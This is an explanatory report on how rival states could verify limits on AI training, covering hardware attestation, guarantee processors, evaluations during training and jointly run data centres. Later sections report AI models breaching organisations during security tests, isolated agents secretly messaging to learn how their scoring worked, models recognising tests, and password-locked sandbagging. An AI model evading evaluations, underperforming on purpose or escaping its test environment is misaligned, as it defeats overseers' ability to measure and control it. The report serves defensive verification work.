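*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) describes how the parts work together. The server's main processor starts a sealed virtual machine and hashes the software it loads. The AI chip starts in its confidential mode. Each then issues a signed report, called an attestation, whose signature can be traced back to the manufacturer. A remote party checks both reports, and the AI chip releases the keys for its encrypted connections only if the check succeeds. A verifier could then compare the reported hash with the one it signed. A match would show that a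 genuine chip had loaded the approved code, without revealing anything about the code, data or weights themselves.

Attestation alone, however, does not stop an owner from switching confidential mode off and training as before, which leaves the verifier without a report. To make the report a requirement, someone must withhold something the run needs until the report arrives. A verifier can withhold its own evaluation code, but not the training data, which the developer already has. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) suggests making chip licences depend on attestation, so that an owner who supplied no evidence would soon have no working chips. It also reports that two companies, Mithril Security and EQTY Lab, are using sealed environments to build credible records of how a model was trained.

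Encryption slows training mainly where chips exchange data. Often, each chip holds a copy of the model and works on different text, and after every step the chips combine their corrections to the model by passing them round a ring. In confidential mode, they must encrypt and check every message. *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured the slowdown on four chips. It was worst for GPT-2-XL, a 2019 model with 1.5 billion parameters, because its training sent many small messages. Packing the corrections into larger messages removed most of the delay. Asad and Grunseid tested larger models on eight of Nvidia's newer B200 chips and found a much smaller slowdown. The last column below applies each slowdown to the example run.

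| Test | Slowdown | Example run, normally 29 days |
|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues, average of all models | 8.68 times | 251 days |
| Same, GPT-2-XL | 41.6 times | 3.3 years |
| Same, GPT-2-XL with larger messages | 3.03 times | 88 days |
| Asad and Grunseid, 41-billion-parameter model, 16-bit numbers | 1.13 times | 33 days |
| Same model, 8-bit numbers | 1.24 times | 36 days |
| Same, 43-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model | 1.11 times | 32 days |

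The two teams used different models and divided the work among the chips in different ways, so newer hardware may explain only part of the improvement. A slowdown of 11 to 13 per cent would add three to four days to the example run, or about $2 million at the rent assumed earlier. But Asad and Grunseid, who work for the confidential-computing company Confidential.ai, tested only one server. The example run would need 1,250 servers. In confidential mode, network cards cannot read an AI chip's memory directly, so data for another server must go through the main processor. Asad and Grunseid measured about 10 gigabytes a second per chip on that route. Large clusters often give each chip a network link of 50 gigabytes a second, so traffic between servers might move at a fifth of its usual speed. They did not measure how this would affect training, or how long attestation takes.

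A new standard for connecting devices securely should eventually remove the detour. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a report by the research organisation FAR.AI on a May 2026 meeting of more than 100 specialists, describes current products as generally unsuitable for large-scale training. Developers would also lose some of the tools they use to find slow code, because Nvidia disables detailed profiling in confidential mode to prevent leaks.

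Running a finished model, as most capability tests do, can involve a much smaller loss of performance. Asad and Grunseid measured a loss of one to three per cent with well-configured software, but 30 to 40 per cent with standard software. In *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026), users of a single H100 waited 21 to 30 per cent longer for answers, depending on the model.

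### A guard processor in a sealed box

Confidential computing requires trust in the AI chip's manufacturer. Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEG, would move the checking to a second processor with a published design that both states could inspect. The *flex HEGs memo* (2024) outlined the idea, and ARIA, a British government research funder, later commissioned three reports on it. In the version that Petrie, Aarne and colleagues describe, this "guarantee processor" sits between the AI chip and the outside world and can read all data and instructions that pass in either direction. A tamper-proof enclosure surrounds both. If anyone tries to open it, the enclosure erases the secret keys and can also blow microscopic fuses that permanently disable the AI chip.

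For the example run, the 10,000 guarantee processors would check the signed package, identify one another and add up their operation counts. The verifier could receive a statement that the run had stayed below its FLOP limit, without learning the exact figure. The states could also program the processors to require several governments' approval for large runs, or to stop training if a model exceeded a set score on a test. To keep the rules current, a guarantee processor could block its chip unless the owner installed an update about every three months.

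Existing chips would need extra hardware. Petrie and Aarne think the guarantee processor could replace a server's network card. They think this would be quicker than redesigning the AI chip, but would make it easier for an attacker to separate the processor from the chip. Building the processor into new AI chips would be more secure. They estimate that changing the leading designs would take one to four years and that older chips would remain useful for frontier work for another 2.7 to 3.9 years, a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years.

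Nobody knows how much FlexHEG would slow chips down. Petrie and Aarne suggest that developers could tolerate a rise in costs of 1 or 2 per cent in ordinary circumstances, 5 per cent if regulations required it and 20 per cent with strong support from leaders. Ansari calls the slowdown from routing all of a chip's traffic through the guarantee processor an open engineering question. Confidential computing gives reason for caution, because its slowdowns arose in the traffic between chips.

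In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart forecast that FlexHEG would take two to five years to design and introduce. They had low confidence in this forecast, which assumed political will comparable to the American response to the attacks of 11 September 2001. No government has made an effort on that scale. The designs have become much more detailed since then, and Petrie and Aarne mention a prototype that measures a chip's power use from outside. But in April 2026 Ansari still classed FlexHEG's metering of operations as a plausible technology without a working prototype. The FAR.AI report lists three organisations, including RAND, that were hiring engineers to build prototypes of verification systems. In *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, Ammann and Dalrymple ask for a publicly backed research programme. Petrie and Aarne's goal of large-scale deployment by 2027 now looks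 unachievable.

### Stolen keys

All these schemes depend on signatures, and a signature cannot be trusted if the wrong party has the key. Each chip that produces attestations contains a private key. A prover who extracted it could use an ordinary computer to sign reports in the chip's name while the chip ran something else. Someone who stole the regulator's key could issue licences for any chip, which is why Petrie suggests requiring signatures from several regulators. The manufacturer's key would be the most useful to steal, since it could make altered firmware look genuine on every chip of that type.

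Researchers have published successful attacks on trusted execution environments from leading chip makers, and some recovered the keys that sign attestations. Lee and colleagues note that Nvidia's security model leaves out side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from physical traces such as timing or power use. That omission may be acceptable in commercial use, but a state that owns the chips can practise on spare ones for years with a national laboratory's equipment. A verifier should assume that such a state can break at least some of its chips.

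The damage this does depends on what the prover wants. To run forbidden code on the whole example cluster, it would have to compromise thousands of chips without leaving visible traces. Stealing a protected model is easier, and Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, warn that one compromised device may be enough. Ansari argues that hardware for treaties should aim to make tampering evident, as nuclear inspectors' seals do, because absolute protection is unrealistic. Tamper-evident hardware would help greatly against large-scale cheating if inspectors checked it, but it would do little against theft, since nobody can take back a stolen model.

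FAR.AI's report concludes that when the adversary is a state, attestations from hardware in its own data centre are probably not enough on their own. The report describes adding measurements from outside the chips as more promising. Other designs would depend less on the prover's chips by tapping the network or re-running samples of the training.

### Hidden weaknesses in the design

China and the United States would also each have reason to suspect a backdoor, a weakness built in on purpose, in a security chip designed in the other country. Aarne and Petrie mention speculation that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two encryption standards. A backdoor in a licensing system would be especially dangerous, because one state might use it to switch off the other's chips.

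Aarne and Petrie's preferred remedy is a joint design in which engineers from both sides must justify every choice. If the states cannot cooperate that closely, each could supply its own guarantee processor, and the device would lock whenever the two processors gave different results. A backdoor in one processor would then be useless unless the other had it too. In Aarne and Petrie's example, using two processors raises the overhead from 5 to 10 per cent. Both states would still have to trust the enclosure around the processors, which might mean putting one state's enclosure inside the other's.

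Someone could also alter the chips at the factory. Aarne and Petrie propose detailed testing of about one finished device in 1,000. If a saboteur had altered 1,000 devices, the sample would have a 63 per cent chance of including at least one of them. The chance would exceed 99.99 per cent if all 10,000 chips in the example run had been altered, but it would be one per cent for ten chips, which might be enough to steal a model. Inspectors would also have to recognise the alteration, and Baker and colleagues list matching a scanned chip against its design files among the problems that still need research.

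### The same code with different inputs

If the keys are safe and the chips contain no backdoor, attestation establishes which program the chips loaded. But the model a training program produces also depends on the training data. If the hash covered only the code, a run on ordinary text and a run on hacking material would produce the same report.

The signed package therefore has to include the data and settings, and the program has to reject everything else. This guarantees that the developer trained on the files it submitted, but the inspectors may have missed something harmful in them. The code may also do something its reviewers did not notice, such as treating a particular string in the data as an instruction to change the training method. The software libraries beneath a typical training program contain millions of lines of code, so there are many places to hide such a feature. Baker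 and colleagues list checking deliberately obscured code as one of the unsolved problems of chip-level verification.

Reinforcement learning widens the gap, because the model produces much of the training material during the run, after the verifier has signed. The package can fix the tasks, the grader and the number of attempts, but no hash can show what the model will learn from them. To find that out, the verifier has to test the trained weights.

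## Running the verifier's tests during training

A verifier that tests the weights during training can halt a run before the model is finished. Several groups have tried parts of the procedure, but their published trials used finished models, so the full cycle described here is still a design.

### One test cycle

Suppose the example run saves a checkpoint for the verifier every day. One cycle would go like this:

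1. The training program saves the checkpoint, which takes up about 2.8 terabytes including the optimizer's state.
2. The prover sends the verifier the hash of the files as its commitment.
3. The verifier's evaluation code and encrypted questions go into a computing environment that both sides have inspected, such as a trusted execution environment. Each side checks the environment's attestation before releasing the key to its own files.
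4. The environment hashes the weights it has received and compares the result with the commitment.
5. The model answers the questions, and a grading program scores the answers.
6. The environment reports a short result and deletes everything else.
7. The two sides apply a rule they agreed on before the run, and training goes on, pauses or stops.

The rule needs numerical thresholds. For a test of knowledge about biological weapons, it might let training continue if the model gets less than 40 per cent right, require a pause for human review between 40 and 60 per cent, and end the run above 60 per cent. The lower threshold should be well below the level that both sides consider dangerous, because the model keeps improving until the next test. The example run uses about 3.5 per cent of its total FLOP in one day.

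The rule also has to allow for chance. On a test of 500 questions, a model whose true score is 38 per cent would reach 40 per cent about one time in five. Three tests at each of 29 checkpoints produce 87 results. If each result independently had a one per cent chance of being a false alarm, the chance of at least one during the run would be 58 per cent. A sensible rule would therefore require a second test with fresh questions before anyone ended the run.

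Training can continue during the tests because they need only a copy of the weights. If the tests take six hours, another 0.9 per cent of the run will be complete when the result arrives. After a bad result, the two sides would also have to decide what happens to the weights produced since the copy was made.

### Trials with secret models and secret questions

Researchers have already tried steps 3 to 6 outside training, first on data rather than models. In 2023, OpenMined and the video platform Dailymotion let outside researchers analyse records of which videos the platform had shown, without letting them see the records, according to *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems* (2025).

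*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes a 2024 trial that OpenMined ran with Anthropic and the UK institute, using stand-ins for the secrets. GPT-2, an old public model, replaced Anthropic's model, and five rows of a biology dataset replaced the institute's questions. A researcher wrote the evaluation code using mock files with the same format as the real ones. Both organisations then reviewed and signed the code, and a sealed environment on an H100 ran it. The process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on one call. Transferring the files, running the test and returning the result took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that. The outside researcher could see the model's architecture, which a developer would want to hide in a real test.

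A trial with real secrets followed in 2026. Until then, outside testers had relied on contracts and on developers' promises not to log their questions (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*). *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes how two outside organisations tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) used questions from MLCommons, an organisation that produces AI benchmarks. These questions covered subjects including weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm, and no model had ever processed them. Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own questions about harmful content in a Singaporean context.

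The weights and AVERI's questions were sent encrypted to a sealed environment with a single H100 in Google's cloud. AVERI decrypted the answers, and its staff judged them. Google could see neither the questions nor the answers, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*. The party that launches such an environment can switch it off but has no other special power over it.

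The code can contain trade secrets too. OpenMined's design lets either side black out parts of its code if software confirms that the hidden parts call only functions on an approved list, none of which can send data out. Google's model depended on proprietary functions that the team could not replace within the project, so AVERI knowingly accepted some code it could not check. Trask and colleagues also concede that outsiders cannot rebuild the environment's operating system to confirm its hash, and that Google's own services signed and verified the attestation. Google owned the model, ran the cloud and checked the evidence, so AVERI had to trust it on points the technology is meant to verify. That would be unacceptable between rival states. The team published no scores.

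The 2026 trial used a model small enough for one chip. A trial by Pour Demain, a Brussels think tank, used GLM-5.1, which has about 744 billion parameters, almost four times as many as the example model. It ran on eight H200 chips. The trial aimed to read the model's activations, the intermediate values it computes while producing an answer, because some problems do not show in the answers alone. It used a commercial service run by Tinfoil. *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026), a post on Tinfoil's website, reports a slowdown from confidential mode of 33 to 38 per cent, compared with 5 to 7 per cent for ordinary use of a model.

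The difference comes from how chips receive instructions. Normally, the software records the hundreds of instructions needed for one token and lets the chip replay them. The tool that copies out activations cannot work during a replay, so the main processor has to send every instruction separately over the encrypted link. Turning off the replay slows the work even without encryption. In one set of timings, a task took 0.445 seconds normally, 1.567 seconds with the tool, and 2.168 seconds with both the tool and confidential mode, which is almost five times the normal time.

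Older sealed hardware is much less practical. *Attestable Audits* (2025) describes a protocol that publishes signed test results in a public registry, where users can check them. The prototype, on Amazon's sealed servers, cost 2.2 times as much as running the model on ordinary processors and 21.7 times as much as on AI chips. NIST, the US federal standards institute, plans to run private evaluations with OpenMined's software.

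### Where the tests run

A verifier could run its tests inside the training program, on separate machines in the same data centre, or elsewhere, on a copy of the checkpoint.

| | Inside the training program | Separate machines on site | Copy taken elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Stay on the prover's training chips | Go to a few machines under joint guard | Leave the prover's site |
| Questions | Enter the prover's chips in encrypted form | Enter machines that the verifier supplies | Stay at a site the verifier trusts |
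| Answers | Stay in the sealed area | Stay on the guarded machines | Open to the verifier unless the two sides restrict access |
| Link to the training run | Direct, because one program does both | Hash, plus evidence from the training chips | Hash, plus evidence about the run and the copying |
| Training during the tests | Stops | Continues | Continues |

The evaluation code would run inside the training program, as part of the signed package. Every so many steps, the program would pause training, test the weights already on the chips with the verifier's questions, and resume. This gives the best evidence that the tested model is the trained one. But it needs a sealed environment across the whole training cluster, which current products cannot provide at practical speed. It would also put the secret questions on thousands of chips that the prover owns and could attack.

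Running the tests on separate machines avoids most of these problems. The example run's 400 gigabytes of weights fit on one server with eight 80-gigabyte chips, and copying them at 10 gigabytes a second takes 40 seconds. Baker and colleagues propose a way to divide control of jointly trusted clusters, which would also suit a locked cage in the prover's data centre. The verifier provides, guards and operates the machines so that it can trust the results, while the prover supervises their use and controls everything that leaves the cage so that it can keep the weights from escaping. If the verifier does not trust the prover's type of chip, the prover can adapt its code to run on another type.

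Taking a copy of the model elsewhere gives the verifier the most freedom. Its experts can follow up on odd answers, adjust the tests and train the model further. Scher and Thiergart suggest using inspectors in a mutually trusted data centre for such work, because it is hard to specify in advance what an open-ended investigation may do. RUSI's *Secure Third Party Access to Frontier AI* (2026) includes a matrix that plots the depth of an outside evaluator's access against the risk. Few provers would let a rival have a copy. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) notes that a developer may have reason to withhold its weights even from some of its own staff.

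The answers need protection as well. A billion tokens of detailed answers would be useful for training a competing model and could also let the prover work out the questions. A national regulator could reasonably read the answers, as AVERI did, but rival states would probably have to accept only scores or pass/fail results. For rival states, separate machines on site look like the best of the three placements with today's technology.

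### Proving that the right model took the test

A matching hash proves that the environment tested the file the prover committed to, but the prover could have doctored that file beforehand. For example, it could fine-tune a copy of the day's checkpoint (train it a little further) so that the copy fails questions about biology, then submit the copy and carry on training the original. Fine-tuning on 100 million tokens would take 1.2e20 FLOP, or 30 seconds on the example's cluster.

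To prevent this, the verifier needs a chain of evidence linking each checkpoint to the next. The training chips would attest to the hash of the checkpoint they loaded in the morning and the hash of the one they saved in the evening. The doctored copy would not be part of that chain unless the prover also continued training from it. If the chips cannot attest reliably, the verifier can re-run a random stretch of training to check whether one checkpoint leads to the next.

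In 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought that matching hashes across training, testing and deployment was solved in principle. They estimated that a usable version would take one to four years, and were unsure whether existing chips could make it secure enough.

The same problem arises when training ends. Developers often modify a model between outside testing and release, so the hashes of the two versions don't match. Scher and Thiergart propose tamper-proof version histories, which could show that the released model differs only slightly from the tested one. Even a slightly changed model would need testing again, since the doctored copy described above also took very little training.

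The verifier can also repeat some tests on the released product, but proof of which model is producing the answers would be better. Participants in the *AViD Workshop 2026* thought such proof was technically feasible with current methods and would also be useful to developers, who want to know whether an insider has tampered with a model. Anthropic has promised a prototype that ties each output to a specific set of weights.

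### Checking the process and testing the model

The verifier's software can examine how the prover trains the model, what the model can do, or both. Checks on training cover the data, the FLOP spent and the training methods. One example, from Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, is checking the claim that training follows agreed code and data. Amodo is a hardware company building a pilot system on a rack of H200 chips.

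| Check | What the software does | Can it run without people today? |
|---|---|---|
| FLOP spent | Works out the total from tokens and parameters, then compares it with chip time | Yes, if the records are genuine |
| Data used | Hashes each file and looks it up in the approved list | Yes, if the records are genuine |
| Forbidden material in the data | Searches the text or applies a classifier | Partly, because disguised material can get through |
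| Forbidden training methods | Compares the code with the whitelist | For exact matches only |
| Knowledge | Scores multiple-choice answers | Yes |
| Programming or hacking skill | Runs the model's work in an isolated practice system | Largely |
| Help with an open-ended plan | Has another model grade the answer | Partly, with experts for doubtful cases |
| Hidden abilities | Fine-tunes a copy and repeats the tests | Partly, because experts have to choose the methods |

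Process checks mostly involve counting and comparing, which software does well. They would have caught the developer in the earlier example who added hacking material to an ordinary dataset, even if the resulting model's hacking skill stayed hidden in tests. But they would not detect a dangerous ability that arose from permitted data. Ability tests could find it only if someone thought to test for it. A rule about what a model can do therefore needs ability tests, and process checks make their results harder to fake.

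A language model could make some of the judgements that now require people. *Auditor in a box* proposes running an open-source model in a sealed environment, where it could repeatedly check a developer's internal practice without disclosing what it read. Both sides would know exactly which model was making the checks, but the prover could practise on its own copy until it found a way to disguise a violation. Scher and Thiergart imagine a jointly built "evaluations bot" that could fine-tune and investigate a rival's model, but nobody has built one that two governments trust.

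### What the tests cost

Testing needs only two of training's six operations per parameter and token. With one billion test tokens at each checkpoint, the example run's basic cost is:

- 2 × 200 billion = 4e11 FLOP a token
- 1 billion × 4e11 = 4e20 FLOP a checkpoint
- 29 × 4e20 = about 1.2e22 FLOP, or 0.12 per cent of the run

This would take the full cluster 100 seconds a day. A billion tokens is also far more than simple tests need, since 500 questions at 1,000 tokens each use only half a million.

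The tests would actually take more chip time than this, partly because models generate text slowly. During training, a chip can process thousands of tokens from a text at once, but a model generates an answer one token at a time, and the chips spend much of that time fetching weights from memory. Suppose a server with eight chips generates 2,000 tokens a second across many answers. Each chip then does only a quarter of the useful work per second that it does in training. One server would need almost six days to generate a billion tokens, and 24 servers would need just under six hours. At this speed, the tests would use about 0.46 per cent of the run's chip time. If the verifier also read the model's internals in every test, and this made the tests five times slower, they would use about 2.3 per cent.

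Long tasks create a delay that extra machines cannot remove. A model trying to break into a practice network needs the result of each step before it can take the next. If one attempt requires a million tokens and the model writes 50 a second, the attempt takes 5.6 hours. A billion tokens would be enough for 1,000 attempts, for instance ten at each of 100 tasks.

Fine-tuning to bring out hidden abilities takes more compute. One round with 100 million tokens takes 1.2e20 FLOP, but evaluators do not know in advance which settings will work. Ten attempts for each of three abilities would take 3.6e21 FLOP, nine times as much as the basic tests. Repeating this at every checkpoint would add one per cent to the run's compute, not counting tests of the fine-tuned copies. Fine-tuning would also require at least 35 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each just to hold the weights and the optimizer's state.

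Idle chips cost far more than any of this. At the rent assumed earlier, the training cluster costs $25,000 an hour. If training stopped for six hours at every checkpoint, the run would take an extra week and cost another $4.4 million, a quarter of its original price. A practical schedule would run a short set of tests every day on copies of the model while training continues. The expensive tests could be run a few times, especially before and after reinforcement learning, and training would pause only if a result justified it.

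### Foreign code next to the weights

Evaluation code needs access to the prover's most valuable files. A hostile verifier could write this code to copy the weights, look for trade secrets or damage the training run.

The main defence is joint code review, followed by cutting the network connection. Limiting the output protects the prover if the reviewers miss something. With three tests that each end in continue, pause or stop, one checkpoint reveals less than five bits of information. Leaking the example's weights at that rate would take almost two billion years. But all 29 checkpoints reveal about 138 bits, which is enough to leak a typical 128-bit encryption key. The environment should therefore contain no keys or files that the test does not need. It should also release results at a fixed time, because evaluation code could otherwise send a message by finishing early or late.

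Baker and colleagues suggest two further precautions. The approved program could let the verifier's tests run the model without reading individual weights. The prover could check the output's content as well as its length when it knows enough about the test to predict the result. Tests that read the model's internals need a wider channel. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* proposes giving these tests a standard interface that provides analytical signals without the raw parameters, and a controlled exit that limits how much anyone could extract.

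To prevent sabotage, the tests should work on a copy of the weights that the training program never loads again. If the tests have to run inside the training program, it can hash the weights before and after each test and stop if the hashes differ. A crash could still hold up 10,000 chips, which is another reason to use separate machines.

The model can also break out of a test. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured security evaluations, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*. The same month, OpenAI agents in another evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had been exchanging messages. It concluded that their main motive was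 apparently to learn how the evaluation's scoring program worked.

A verifier that tests for hacking skill must therefore secure the environment against the model as well as the prover. The machines should have no physical connection to the training cluster or the internet during the test, because software settings that block a connection can be wrong. The scoring program should run where the model cannot reach it. Trask and colleagues speculate that a sealed environment would halt at once if a model altered its own weights or the test software, because the hash would no longer match. But in their design, the hardware hashes each layer of software as it loads, so it would have to repeat the hashing during the test to catch a later change.

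### Training towards the tests

Test questions often leak into training data, even when nobody intends to cheat. Trask and colleagues cite a 2024 analysis by Xu and colleagues, who found strong evidence of such leaks in roughly half of the 31 models they examined. A leak raises the score on most benchmarks, but developers want a low score on a test for dangerous abilities. A developer could therefore use leaked questions to teach the model to get those questions wrong, and the model would keep the rest of its knowledge.

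Secret questions make this harder, and changing them limits the damage from a leak. The verifier would need 14,500 questions for each subject to give 500 new ones at each of 29 checkpoints. The questions would have to be equally difficult at each checkpoint, or the score would change even when the model had not. Writing thousands of expert questions on biological weapons is expensive, and the collection would need guarding. A verifier could reuse some questions to compare checkpoints if the sealed environment had kept them secret.

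A developer can also learn from the test results without seeing the questions, by submitting many versions of a model and keeping whichever passes. Trask and colleagues mention a similar practice on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of language models, where one laboratory tested 27 private versions and then published the best. The verifier can prevent this by accepting only one committed checkpoint at each agreed time. Process checks would also help, because a large batch of training examples with deliberately wrong answers about biology should stand out in the data.

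### Models that recognise a test

Even if the questions stay secret, a model may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness. In September 2025, Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, and OpenAI published *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. It reports that during an experimental OpenAI run, the share of test cases in which the model's written reasoning mentioned being evaluated rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent. These figures are a lower bound, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

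The problem has since begun to limit what outside testers can conclude. According to Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Apollo saw so much evaluation awareness in early versions that it did not expect to learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments. Anthropic had earlier tried suppressing the internal activity associated with recognising a test in Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the model then misbehaved somewhat more often. Such experiments require access to the model's internals, which is why Pour Demain's trial matters despite its slow speed.

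Sealed test environments may make it easier for a model to recognise that it is being tested, because few real users work on a machine with no network and a fixed list of questions. More realistic tests would help, but they are harder to isolate. Repeated testing partly addresses the problem, because if the model's awareness of tests grows during training, it will have affected the early checkpoints' results less, and those results can serve as a baseline. A model deserves a closer look if it keeps getting better at general biology while its score on weapons questions suddenly stalls or drops.

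Test recognition does the most harm when a model uses it to underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. The UK AI Security Institute tried ten ways of detecting sandbagging in a contest between two of its own teams. One team trained five models. Some performed badly unless the prompt contained a password, and the others were decoys. The team also gave models odd habits, such as using too many double negatives, to mislead the other team. The second team could not reliably tell the sandbagging models from the decoys. A little further training on the task brought out the hidden ability, but it also improved some models that were not sandbagging, so a higher score did not prove that a model had been.

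A verifier can apply a limit on ability to the score after fine-tuning, without proving that deception caused the lower score before. This works only if the evaluators know the task well enough to provide good training examples and the model does not resist the training. Scher and Thiergart warn that it may be impossible to prove that a test has brought out everything a sufficiently advanced system can do.

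## Training in a jointly controlled data centre

The methods described so far leave the prover in charge of its data centre, and the verifier sees little of what happens there. At a shared training site, the verifier would have its own staff and equipment in the building before, during and after the run. The prover would have to extract any keys from a chip in front of the verifier's guards. The verifier could also watch every restart and cut the power if the prover ignored an order to pause.

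Rival states have never built a jointly controlled data centre, and the proposed designs differ on who would own it and where it would be located.

### The size of the site

An H100-generation AI chip needs about 1.2 kilowatts, including its share of the server, network and cooling equipment, so the example run's 10,000 chips would need about 12 megawatts. At 2025 prices the chips would cost a little over $300 million, and the building and power supply might bring the total to $400 million, which two governments could easily afford.

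Frontier training needs far more. A run of 5e26 FLOP, which is Epoch AI's figure for the largest run, would occupy about 145,000 such chips for 100 days and need about 174 megawatts. Developers also need chips to run experiments and serve customers, and the largest current sites draw hundreds of megawatts. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* notes that large AI data centres often require gigawatts, and that securing power and a grid connection can take years in parts of the United States. A shared site for all frontier training would therefore be a very large construction project, unless the states sharing it converted an existing data centre.

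Converting an existing data centre would save time, but the verifier would not have watched its construction. The United States had this problem with its new embassy in Moscow, where it stopped work in 1985 after finding listening devices in concrete parts that Soviet workers had cast. American workers later rebuilt the top floors. Inspectors at a converted data centre would have to search for hidden cables and rooms, and would probably want to replace much of the network equipment.

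### Who controls what

"Joint control" can mean many things, because a data centre has several layers and different parties can hold each of them. One plausible division for two rival states would be:

| Layer | Who would hold it | What the verifier could enforce |
|---|---|---|
| Land and jurisdiction | The host state, which gives up some rights by treaty | Entry at any hour and legal immunity for its staff |
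| Power | Both sides, each with its own circuit breaker | A shutdown within seconds, and a check of declared chip use against the meter |
| Perimeter | Guards from both sides at every gate | A joint search of everything that goes in or out |
| Chips and their supply | The prover owns them, and both sides keep the inventory | A ceiling on FLOP, and removal of sample chips for examination |
| Network | The prover runs it, and each side attaches its own monitors | A limit on outgoing data, and a record of traffic |
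| System software | Both sides sign every version | Only approved training code, with evaluation code built in |
| Staff | The prover's engineers, accompanied by the verifier's | No work on a machine by one side alone |

The system software includes the scheduler, the program that starts jobs and assigns chips to them. Joint control of the scheduler would let the verifier install evaluation code without relying on the prover to run it. Staff from both sides would review the code, sign its hash and load it together. The scheduler would then run the code at the agreed checkpoints, and would not start any version of the training program that left it out.

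A run should need both sides' keys to start, but either side should be able to stop it alone. Normally the verifier would stop it with a software command that first saves a checkpoint. If the prover blocked the command, the verifier could cut the power with its own circuit breaker, but any progress since the last checkpoint would be lost.

A verifier could use the right to stop a run to harass the developer. In the example, three idle days would cost the developer $1.8 million. The agreement could give each side a fixed allowance of hours per run in which it could stop training without explanation, and send longer disputes to a panel, with training suspended until the panel decided. A verifier acting in bad faith could still use its whole allowance on every run.

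Training suits a closed site because it takes in a lot of data but has to send out very little. The example run's 33 terabytes of text could arrive on drives. If the agreement limited the outgoing connection to 10 kilobits a second, sending the 400 gigabytes of weights over it would take ten years. The engineers could still send about 1,250 characters of progress reports every second. A site that also answered customers' questions would need a much faster connection, which would be harder to police.

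To enforce the limit, the verifier would need a network tap, a device that copies the traffic on a cable. *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* estimates that tapping a data centre's external connections would cost less than 0.01 per cent of the data centre's cost, or under $40,000 for a $400 million site. Tapping the much faster traffic between machines inside would cost an estimated 0.2 to 1.5 per cent, or $800,000 to $6 million, and would probably have to rely on random samples.

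Both sides also have to trust the monitoring equipment. According to *If you can't trust, then verify*, the United States and Russia never agreed on a chip design they could both trust, even after decades of arms-control talks, though each was willing to trust its own chips. The design in MIRI's system overview does not require mutually trusted chips. Taps capture the evidence, and separate machines with no network connection evaluate it. At a shared site, each state could put its own tap on the same cable, and a difference between the two records would show that something was wrong.

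The choice of equipment also depends on what the agreement forbids. Amodo wants companies and governments to say which claims matter most, because some verification tools can check only one claim. The states would have to settle most of their rules before equipping the data centre.

### Inspectors at missile plants and nuclear sites

Rival states have allowed each other's inspectors to live beside sensitive factories before. Under the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, the United States could station up to 30 inspectors at a Soviet missile plant in Votkinsk, and the Soviet Union could do the same at a plant in Utah. American monitors stayed at Votkinsk under START, the 1991 treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, until it expired in December 2009. The monitors watched the perimeter and the gates. They could check departing vehicles large enough to carry a missile but had no right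 to roam the production halls.

Gate checks would work well for tracking chips. The example cluster has about 1,250 heavy servers, which nobody could carry out unnoticed, so guards could keep the inventory accurate enough to set a ceiling on FLOP. The checks would be much less effective at protecting the weights, which fit on a portable drive. They also would not show what the chips were computing.

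The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. Its inspectors seal equipment inside nuclear plants, leave cameras running between visits and, at some sites, share measuring instruments with the operator. Inspectors at a data centre could use similar seals and cameras on server cabinets and cable ducts. But the IAEA cannot switch off a plant. It reports violations to its board, which can refer them to the UN Security Council. A verifier with its own circuit breaker and a veto over the software would have more power than the IAEA or the monitors at Votkinsk.

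Both precedents also depended on the host's continued consent. North Korea expelled the IAEA's inspectors at the end of 2002 and tested its first nuclear weapon in October 2006, so other governments had almost four years to respond. A state that expelled inspectors from the example site would need at most 29 days to finish the run.

### Four ways to share a site

The smallest change would be to station foreign inspectors at a national site. The prover would keep its land, chips and engineers, and the verifier would add guards, taps and some control over the software. States could start quickly by using existing data centres, and each would keep its industry at home. The drawback, which North Korea exposed, is that the host can expel the inspectors and keep everything else. The arrangement would therefore give warning of a violation but could not prevent one.

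Two rivals could instead own and run one site together. Each would hold keys that the other needed, so neither could start a run there in secret. However, they would have to agree on every repair and software update, and their engineers would work side by side for years with access to the same equipment. If the site were in China or the United States, the host country could also take it by force.

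Putting the data centre in a third country would avoid giving either rival that advantage. Distance is not much of an obstacle to training, since the data can be shipped on drives and engineers can send short commands. But according to Brookings, whether some American AI computing should move overseas is already a central and increasingly political question, even for sites without a rival's inspectors. The host country would also gain influence, because it could delay visas, raise the price of electricity or demand access to the finished models. A weak host might be unable to protect the site from either rival.

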